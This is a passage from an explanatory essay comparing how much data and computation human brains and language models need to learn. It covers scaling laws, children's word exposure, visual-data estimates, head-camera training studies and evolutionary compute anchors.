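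However, the essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) that networks look about as efficient as people in many direct comparisons. A trained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, and models have learned an unfamiliar language from a book. So no single ratio describes the gap, which is small for grammar but seems very large for driving and much professional work.

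Companies could still use models for that work even if the gap is very large. Patel notes that a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a programmer would never be worth training, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of uses.

### Would a brain-sized network need less text?

Larger networks usually learn more from each token, so people may need less text than models because their brains are larger. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

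A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and its amount of training data, can test this. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They also introduced a model called Chinchilla, which had N = 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters and trained on D = 1.4 × 10¹² tokens. Their formula is

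L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the average error in predicting the next token. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937.

With infinitely many parameters, the middle term would disappear. The data term could then rise to 0.084 + 0.163 = 0.247 without making the model any worse, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of

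(0.247/0.163)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.4.

The model would still need about 320 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times what a child hears. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would get most of the benefit, cutting the requirement by a factor of 3.9.

Patel gives a saving of about tenfold for a model with the best balance of size and data for its training compute, and the formula gives 8.5-fold for any such model. Chinchilla's saving is smaller because the model was already larger than the formula recommends for its training compute. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, which raised Chinchilla's saving to about sevenfold. All of these savings are far too small to close a 150,000-fold gap.

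The researcher Carl Shulman has argued from scaling laws that a network as large as the brain "should" train for far longer than a human life. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing data in proportion to network size. At that ratio, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the rate children hear words, that would take 260 million years. Even if each waking second counted as one token, it would take 95 million years.

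"Should" here means only that a network trained this way would reach the lowest error for its training compute. A network can learn a great deal with less training, as children do. An animal's lifespan limits how much data it can collect, so it may benefit from growing a brain that is very large for the experience it will get. Developers can give a smaller network more text instead. Shulman's argument helps to explain why brains are so large compared with what they learn from, but not how they learn from so few words, because under the same scaling law the benefit of greater size is less than tenfold.

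### Where the formula may fail

The scaling law may be wrong at this extreme. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Those networks generally trained on more tokens than they had parameters, whereas a child has about a million synapses for every word they hear. The formula also adds the error from limited size to the error from limited data, and the experiments could not show whether this remains accurate when parameters outnumber tokens by a million to one. The formula was also not meant for a learner that goes over a small text many times.

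The calculation also fixes the error at a lower level than people reach. Oh and Linzen explain that large language models predict the next word much better than human readers do, partly because they store so many facts. For example, a model is more likely than most readers to correctly predict the name of the city where Elvis Presley was born. A network that only had to predict as well as a person could make more errors and would need less text.

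It is hard to say how much less. For 100 million tokens and infinitely many parameters, the formula gives an error of 4.05, equivalent to choosing among 57 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with seven for Chinchilla. If the formula is right, a network of this kind, of any size, would predict text very poorly if trained on only as much language as a child hears.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied training with little text and unlimited computation in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They used 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. When they made the network larger or repeated the text more often, the network eventually overfitted, meaning it fitted its training text so closely that it got worse at predicting new text. They prevented this with about thirty times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters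 towards zero. Combining the predictions of several networks helped further. They estimated that, at its limit, the best combination would match their starting method with about a fifth as much data. That is a large gain from a few changes to training, but far smaller than the gap between models and people.

Branwen proposes a much bigger change, which is to train a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words of very diverse text. He suggests that present networks settle too quickly on memorising their data and on shortcuts that work for common cases, while brains forget most details and find more general rules. In his proposal, the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, would repeatedly swing between high and low. High rates are meant to move the network away from solutions based on memorising, and low rates to let it settle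 into better ones.

Researchers found an effect called "grokking" in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a general method and starts to solve the new ones too. Branwen expects a brain-sized network to do the same across many skills, after appearing to fail for most of its training.

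The proposal is speculative, as Branwen says, and almost nobody has experimented with unusual ways of training networks this large. Kim's results give it some support, since they also came from large networks, strong limits on memorising and many passes over the text. But a fivefold reduction in data at 200 million tokens is weak evidence for a reduction of many thousandfold. Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic and image recognition, where a small experiment could show whether the method makes networks improve faster on hard problems.

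### What a child's words prove

Children can learn a language from 100 million words, so that figure is an upper bound on what a learner with a human's prior, senses and social contact needs. The minimum may be far lower, because a child in the quietest home in the recordings would have heard only about 15 million adult words by age thirteen.

The proof does not cover a network that starts from random parameters and receives only text. It also does not cover subjects a child doesn't know, such as medicine and law.

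A child's word count also can't predict how much text present methods need. A developer who had estimated Llama 3's training data at 100 million words would have been too low by a factor of 150,000. Measuring how much text a method needs takes experiments on networks that use it, like those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the amount may change with the method.

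## Does a lifetime of seeing and hearing make up the difference?

Children hear far fewer words than a language model reads, but they spend their waking hours looking at and handling the things people talk about. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had taken from text. If that is the right way to count, children learn from more data than language models do and only seem to be more sample-efficient.

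### LeCun's calculation

LeCun gave the totals in an interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, lists the factors behind them. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. Each eye's optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun allows ten bytes per second for each fibre:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 1,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

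For text, he used 10¹³ tokens, roughly all the public text on the internet, at two bytes each. That comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Some models now train on more. At Patel's upper estimate of 100 trillion tokens, the child has taken in about 6 times as much data as the model, down from about 58 times.

The least certain factor is the ten bytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that each spike carries about two bits and that strong stimuli can drive the optic nerve's fibres at 50 spikes per second. They treat the resulting 12.5 bytes per second for each fibre as a maximum. Kristin Koch and colleagues, who recorded from guinea pig retinas, estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, a tenth of what the whole optic nerve would carry at that maximum. The rate inside the eye is much higher. Six million cones,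 the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can each transmit about 270 bits per second, and the retina compresses their signals before sending them on.

LeCun has since lowered his figure. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in a 2026 talk he put the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The child's total implies slightly less than one byte per fibre per second.

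The table applies each rate to both eyes for 16,000 hours and compares the result with LeCun's original 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text.

| Rate used | Both eyes, per second | Bytes by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones (Zheng and Meister) | 400 megabytes | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,150 times as much |
| Optic nerve, maximum (Zheng and Meister) | 25 megabytes | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 72 times |
| Optic nerve (LeCun, 2024) | 20 megabytes | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times |
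| Optic nerve (Koch) | 2.5 megabytes | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 times |
| Optic nerve (LeCun, 2026) | 1.7 megabytes | 10¹⁴ | 5 times |
| Perception and action, 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 1.25 bytes | 7 × 10⁷ | 1/280,000 |

Estimates of how much data the eye alone supplies differ by a factor of 230. If we count only what people can take in and act on, the model has had far more data than the child.

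The other senses add less to LeCun's original total. A forum post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, puts sound at 0.18 megabytes per second, the rate of a compact disc, which would add 10¹³ bytes by age four. It also counts four million touch receptors at 8 bits per second each, which would add about 2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Both figures are high estimates, because the nerves behind the receptors probably carry less data.

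### Why the bytes are hard to compare

LeCun's estimate counts 1.2 gigabytes for every minute of a child's vision, whether the child is looking at a blank wall or visiting a zoo. Most of what people see repeats what they saw a moment earlier, and video compression reduces this kind of repetition. A high-definition film streams at about 5 million bits per second. At that rate, 16,000 hours would fill 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes, less than twice LeCun's figure for text.

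But text can be compressed too. Chinchilla's prediction error was equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step, which is 2.8 bits per token instead of the 16 that LeCun allows. If both the text and the child's sensory input were compressed, the child would have about ten times as much data. The comparison is still loose, because video streaming also discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss.

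LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage. A network that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs those parts to be related to the rest, and it would learn nothing from random noise. This explains why a network can learn from video, but it doesn't make a byte of video worth as much as a byte of text. In the same interview, LeCun points out that when a camera pans around a room, no system could predict the texture of the carpet. He wants networks to ignore such details, though his 10¹⁵ bytes include them.

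People also discard most of what reaches their eyes. Zheng and Meister suggest asking guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the scene, which the guests do badly. How useful the information people keep is depends on the task. Watching someone pour water for a few minutes teaches more about pouring than a page of text does, but it doesn't teach historical facts such as the date of a battle.

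*The data black hole at the center of AI* shows how arbitrary the conversion from sensory input to tokens can be. Patel estimates that the senses together deliver tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At two bytes per token, LeCun's 2024 count comes to more than 500 trillion tokens by age four.

The count does set one firm limit, which is that people can't learn more from their senses than their senses deliver. If W is the state of the world, S the signals from the senses and M what the brain retains of those signals, then

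I(W; M) ≤ I(W; S),

where I is the information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. Processing the signals can lose information about the world but can't add any. The limit is too high to be useful, though. LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes are about twenty times the 59 terabytes that all the brain's synapses could hold, so a child can't have kept more than a small part of them.

Like the child's word count, the total is an upper limit on how much data learning requires, but only for a learner with a child's brain, body and upbringing. A developer therefore can't use it to decide how much video to buy.

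### Training networks on a child's view

Training a network on a child's experience is a better way to find out what that experience can teach. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, using 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video contained 37,500 utterances and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not.

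The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. On scenes from the child's own life, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%, which shows that the network had learned from words and objects occurring together. On photographs of single objects against a white background, the network scored only 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%.

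In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the training separately on recordings of three children, and all three networks learned to match words with objects. Brenden Lake, a psychologist who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. The first study supports his claim for familiar objects in familiar rooms, but the low score on new photographs suggests that 61 hours of recordings taught the network little about what a ball or a spoon looks like elsewhere.

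Networks trained on images without words show a similar shortfall. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on 194 hours of one child's video and tested them on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places. For some of the tests, they had to train a small extra layer on labelled examples. On average, the best network scored 70% as high as one trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. An untrained network scored 19%.

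Adding the other two children's video brought the total to 472 hours but raised the relative score only from 69.7% to 70.2%. Orhan and Lake expected more video to help, since 472 hours amounted to only 40 days of seeing. In a later experiment on moving images, described in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on one child's video could learn to recognise actions from a few labelled examples, and that these networks did improve with more data.

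The largest set of recordings comes from BabyView, which also supplied the transcripts Feng and colleagues used to train language models. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. The researchers separated learning to see from learning words by freezing the part of the network that processes images. The network matched words to photographs of objects with 81.6% accuracy when that part had already been trained on 1.7 billion internet images, and with far lower accuracy when it had been trained only on the children's video. Both versions could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the weaker one probably had trouble finding the object in a cluttered room while someone was talking.

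Only about 10% of the frames showed something that the speaker was referring to, because adults often talk about things that aren't in view, such as bedtime while they are in the kitchen. Training on those frames alone raised the network's score to 88.8%, so including the other 90% had lowered it.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this mismatch in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of BabyView, without any earlier training on internet data, and tested them with two-choice questions about words and grammar. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The better of the two designs scored 66.5% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs. It scored 61.2% even when the researchers gave three-quarters of those photographs the wrong captions.

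### Learning to see from twelve days of video

Another network learned a great deal from the same source, which suggests that these failures don't come from a lack of information in a child's view. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. It received all of the first frame and a tenth of the second, and had to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network could use the visible patches of the second to work out how those things had moved.

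The researchers tested what the network had learned by altering its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they moved one small patch of the cup and checked which other parts of the picture the network moved with it. In similar tests, the network tracked motion and judged which of two points was farther away about as well as many systems trained for those tasks on human labels. It also predicted what would happen when a hand pushed or lifted an object, with nearly perfect scores in most categories.

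A version trained on 132 hours from one child, or twelve days of waking life, did about as well on most tasks. So for these basic visual skills, a well-designed learner needs less than 1% of the hours in LeCun's calculation.

Aw's network learns by reconstructing missing pixels, an approach LeCun had called "a complete failure" in 2024. It succeeds, but at different tasks. LeCun was judging such networks mainly by how well they recognised objects, and Aw's network does not learn what anything is called. It also can't predict far ahead, and the researchers did not test whether it represents hidden objects as still existing. They designed its procedures for extracting depth and outlines by hand, and these are part of the system's prior, so not everything was learned from the video.

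More hours of experience don't fully explain the children's advantage. BabyView's 2,441 hours amount to about seven months of waking life. One-year-olds have had more experience than that, yet Frank's group estimates that they recognise few of the words in the test. In their second year, children improve much faster than the networks do with additional data, so the networks are ahead at first but fall behind later. Something about the child changes, perhaps memory, attention or the ability to tell what a speaker means.

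The head-camera results show that several current methods learn little language from this kind of video. They don't show that children are born knowing about objects or words, because the camera misses much of what a child receives. Its images are blurred, and it can't record touch or show exactly where the child is looking.

### People who grow up blind or deaf

Patel points out that children born blind grow up with the same general intelligence as everyone else. By LeCun's 2024 figure and the forum post's generous rates for touch and hearing, they miss more than 80% of the data that other children receive, so if visual data made up for the shortage of words, they should be at an enormous disadvantage.

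Developmental studies largely support him. Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, mostly toddlers, with those of sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but used similar kinds of words. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who had learned her own meaning for "look". When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads.

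Blind people also learn about appearances. In a 2019 study by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, adults blind from birth largely agreed with sighted people about the size, shape and skin texture of animals. They agreed least about colour, although sighted people find it the easiest of the four to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people had inferred much of what they knew from facts such as what kind of animal something is, instead of memorising descriptions.

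Blind people show that language and general reasoning don't require sight, so an upper bound on the data these need should exclude what comes through the optic nerve. But blind people still learn from touch, hearing and movement, so their example doesn't show that text alone would be enough. It is consistent with LeCun's broader claim that intelligence needs grounding in some kind of reality. His count of visual bytes, though, doesn't explain how children learn so much from so few words.

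Deaf children are the opposite case, because they see normally but may get little language. Those whose parents sign to them from birth learn to sign at about the same ages as hearing children learn to talk. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children get little usable language in their first years.

The harm from missing language in early childhood can be permanent. Elissa Newport (1990) tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least thirty years. Those who began after the age of twelve had mastered basic word order, but they made more errors with the changes in a sign's form that carry grammar than those who had learned from birth. Learning any new language late could cause such errors, so Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) compared two groups of deaf adults who had learned to sign at school age or later. Those who had heard and spoken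 a language before going deaf did well, while those who had little language of any kind in early childhood did much worse.

The second group had seen and touched the world throughout childhood, but neither that experience nor decades of signing afterwards made up for the language they had missed. The order in which people receive their data evidently matters, and a total in bytes or words cannot reflect it.

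Patel also argues that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is enough for general intelligence. He gives no count of the signs they see, and a child in a signing family may receive a great deal of language. Without a measurement of that, his argument can't lower the upper limit on how many words general intelligence requires.

### Does a learner have to act?

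Children choose much of what they experience, such as when they turn objects over or ask what things are called. *EgoActive*, a paper about wearable sensors for infants, notes that babies seek out information and that learning to hold up their heads and move around changes what they can find. A network trained on head-camera video benefits from the child's choices, as Orhan and Lake point out, but it can't choose what to look at.

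A learner that can choose its examples can need far less data. Suppose a row of 1,000 switches is off up to some point and on after it. A learner that picks which switch to check can start in the middle and halve the possibilities each time, finding the boundary in about ten checks. A learner that sees switches at random has to wait until it has seen the two on either side of the boundary, which takes 1,500 examples on average. In both cases, each example provides at most one bit of information.

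An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) suggests that action matters for sight. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around a striped drum and pulled another in a basket. Both saw nearly the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid a visible drop. The carried kittens did so only after they had been free to move around for some time.

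Some of the benefit of acting may come from the images it produces, which a passive network can also use. Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023) trained networks on videos of people handling objects in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*. Networks that learned to treat different views of one object as alike became better at classifying images, without handling any objects themselves.

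Walking and crawling seem to matter less for language. Sieratzki and Woll (2002) studied young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, and found that their language developed, if anything, early. These children could still look where they liked and ask questions, and those actions may help most with learning to talk.

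## Does evolution count as part of a brain's training?

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Neither has had time to learn these skills, so a count of what an animal experiences in its lifetime leaves out whatever it inherited. Human babies are far less capable at birth, but their brains don't start out blank either.

Leaving out evolution could enormously understate the computation that goes into training a brain. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. The best-known estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times as much. How much of that should count as part of a brain's training depends on what evolution passed on.

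*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most of what animals do is innate. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. In other cases, animals inherit a framework that experience fills in. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, their brains already form a map in which particular neurons fire in particular places, but the pups still have to learn the places. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and then learn whose faces they are.

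### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, but much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. So 750 megabytes is a generous upper limit on the genetic instructions for building a brain.

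Zador compares the genome with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The 37-bit figure applies if any neuron could connect to any other. If each neuron connected to one in ten of the neurons within its reach, as in the model by Knoblauch and colleagues, the wiring would take only 4.7 bits per synapse, but the genome would still be nearly 80,000 times too small.

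The full wiring of a very small brain can fit in a genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a full list of its connections takes fewer than 60,000 bits. Its genome is easily large enough to hold that list, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Genes can't specify each connection in a larger brain such as a human's, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". They must instead specify rules for making connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. Real brains need more complicated rules, but they seem to reuse them, since the wiring of the visual cortex is much like that of the auditory cortex.

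A short rule can take a lot of work to carry out. One of Zador's examples is to state the rules of Go and ask for the network that plays it as well as possible. That instruction would fit on a page, but AlphaZero played millions of games to follow it. The size of the genome therefore limits how long the inherited instructions can be, but we can't infer from it how much computation or experience a brain needs to follow them.

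Short instructions can also encode a good deal of skill. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022) treated innate ability as a lossy compression of an artificial network, meaning one that discards some detail. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the restored networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training.

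Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even be useful, since it favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations, over rules that fit one situation closely. He points out that a lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been larger. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences that may carry few instructions.

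### How much computation did evolution do?

The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from Cotra's 2020 forecast. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, sets out her calculation before criticising it. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals are tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and that each did 10⁴ FLOP/s:

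10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The number of nematodes could be ten times higher or lower. Including people would change the estimate little, despite their much larger brains. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform slightly less computation than the nematodes, and for almost all of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier estimate by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, and multiplied the total by ten to include other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons, which they assumed had existed for a billion years. They estimated that simulating all billion years within one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although the factors they list give 10³⁴ at the low end. The range is wide because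 the neuron models they consider take from about one FLOP/s per neuron to ten billion.

Ahuja and Schmidt take a third approach in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They convert the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP, using the rate achieved by a human brain or a whole human body. They consider the results upper bounds because most living things probably compute less efficiently.

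| Estimate | Basis | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy, converted at the body's rate | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy, converted at the brain's rate | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | 10²¹ nematodes at 10⁴ FLOP/s | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most abstract models | 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neuron models | 10²⁵ neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
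| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley model | 10²⁵ neurons at 1.2 million FLOP/s | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |

The energy figures are less certain than they seem. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, and at that rate 600 million years of sunlight would power about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's bounds are millions of times lower, so they must depend on further assumptions about how much of the energy went into computation.

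All of these totals are far larger than the compute used in any training run. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra's nematodes would perform that much computation in four seconds. But Llama 3 learned from text that people had written, so it benefited from evolved brains without having to repeat their evolution.

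Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. Neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so a computer that repeated evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If every nematode needed its own Minecraft world, the total would be 50 million times larger, or 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sharing worlds would reduce the total, while simulating a realistic planet could increase it much further. Sempere does not claim to know how large the correction should be.

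Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment might work better than a realistic one, because its designers could make it reward reasoning. Much of natural selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems rather than on intelligence, and many animals died too young to benefit from learning. Avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing among these figures. So 10⁴¹ FLOP is a rough estimate of the computation nervous systems have done, and a deliberate search for intelligence could need much more or much less.

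### Is evolution a brain's pretraining?

Developers first train a language model on general text (pretraining), then adjust it for particular tasks with far less data (fine-tuning). Some people who think the gap between how much language children and models learn from is misleading compare evolution to pretraining and a lifetime to fine-tuning. On this view, we should compare a child's 100 million words with the small amount of data used in fine-tuning, rather than with the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.

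Zador describes two nested processes, an outer loop in which evolution improves a species over generations and an inner loop in which each animal learns. When an artificial network starts from random parameters, its training has to do the work of both loops. He suggests, half seriously, that "supervised learning" could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

People rely on knowledge they already have when they take on a new task. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple computer game with ladders, keys and enemies. Players finished the ordinary version in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about what each object was, players took more than twenty minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Removing these cues hardly affected an artificial agent on a similar game, because the agent had never used them.

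However, the experiment does not show where the players' knowledge came from. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so at least some of it came from experience, just as years of moving around help a teenager learn to drive. The analogy with pretraining is much stronger if childhood counts as part of the pretraining, but then the analogy no longer explains how children learn so much from so little.

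Patel rejects the evolutionary version in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that leading models fill terabytes and that the genome is too small to store that many trained parameters. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is four times the correct figure, so the correct figure makes his argument stronger. The argument rules out people inheriting a trained network connection by connection.

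The genome's limited size doesn't rule out inherited knowledge in a more compact form. The genome can hold about 6 billion bits, six times what Landauer estimated an adult remembers. A network would need 3 billion parameters to memorise that much, at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Even a small part of the genome could hold a useful set of instincts, such as a mouse's defensive response to a shape looming overhead. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so more room for inherited knowledge doesn't explain why people are more intelligent.

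How recently a skill was invented also limits how much evolution can have prepared brains for it. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Programming is less than a century old, so natural selection has not had time to prepare brains for it, yet many people learn it. Even abstract thought may be recent in evolutionary terms. Zador quotes Moravec calling it "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

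People must therefore learn these skills with abilities that evolved for other purposes. This is a problem for the claim that evolution supplied the equivalent of trillions of words of text, but less so for the broader analogy between evolution and pretraining, because pretraining also prepares a model for tasks that did not appear in its training text.

Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions rather than parameters. Hyperparameters are the settings of a learning process, such as the learning rate. A loss function defines the quantity that learning reduces, and a brain's equivalents might include hunger, pain and curiosity. Hyperparameters and loss functions could both fit into a short set of instructions. Zador similarly notes that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy most or all of its connections, whereas animals pass on only what fits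 in the genome.

If this is right, evolution is more like the research that goes into designing a network than like pretraining. Developers don't include decades of failed designs when they report a model's training compute. Likewise, the 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolution should not count towards the compute used to train one brain, and it is fair to compare a human lifetime with a single training run. This comparison leaves out the search for the design, which matters a great deal for developers who don't yet have one.

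The way trained models learn new skills is further evidence against the analogy between pretraining and evolution. If pretraining did for a model what evolution does for a person, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. Patel's example of programming languages, in which models need examples from hundreds of experts, suggests that models often learn more slowly.

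Byrnes makes a similar point about driving. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all the data used to train a self-driving car. But he says no known general learning method could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he expects a company would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

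One reply is that such a network might be too large for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. This may explain why cars don't use the method, but the network could still run in a data centre. Showing it drive a simulated car there would be a much better reply to Byrnes than an argument about memory.

### Would the same search succeed again?

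Evolution produced human intelligence, so its total computation looks like an upper bound on what a search for intelligence requires. Sempere finds this persuasive, provided that the total includes the computation in the environment. But evolution depends on chance, and a second run of the same size might fail, so the amount of computation that succeeded once may be less than a search would usually need.

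Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we can tell how lucky evolution was. They describe a case in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, and another in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who looks back at their history finds that intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a developer should expect to repeat evolution about a million times, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP by Cotra's estimate.

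Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Someone who knows this discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the group of observers that exists. A person is certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads, but has only a 1% chance of it after tails. The probability of heads is therefore

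1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the room number cancels this advantage, making the two outcomes equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes the easy case about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as before, because that many more planets would have observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to settling a factual question this way with so little evidence. The self-sampling assumption leads to a more cautious conclusion. If we compare ourselves only with other evolved intelligent beings, we can't infer anything from our own existence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, and we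 have to look for other clues.

Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence of how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence among our ancestors, but not anywhere else. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent largely independently of our ancestors. So the path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal can't have required extraordinary luck, unless the luck came in something that these animals share. But their intelligence might be of a kind that could never develop to a human level.

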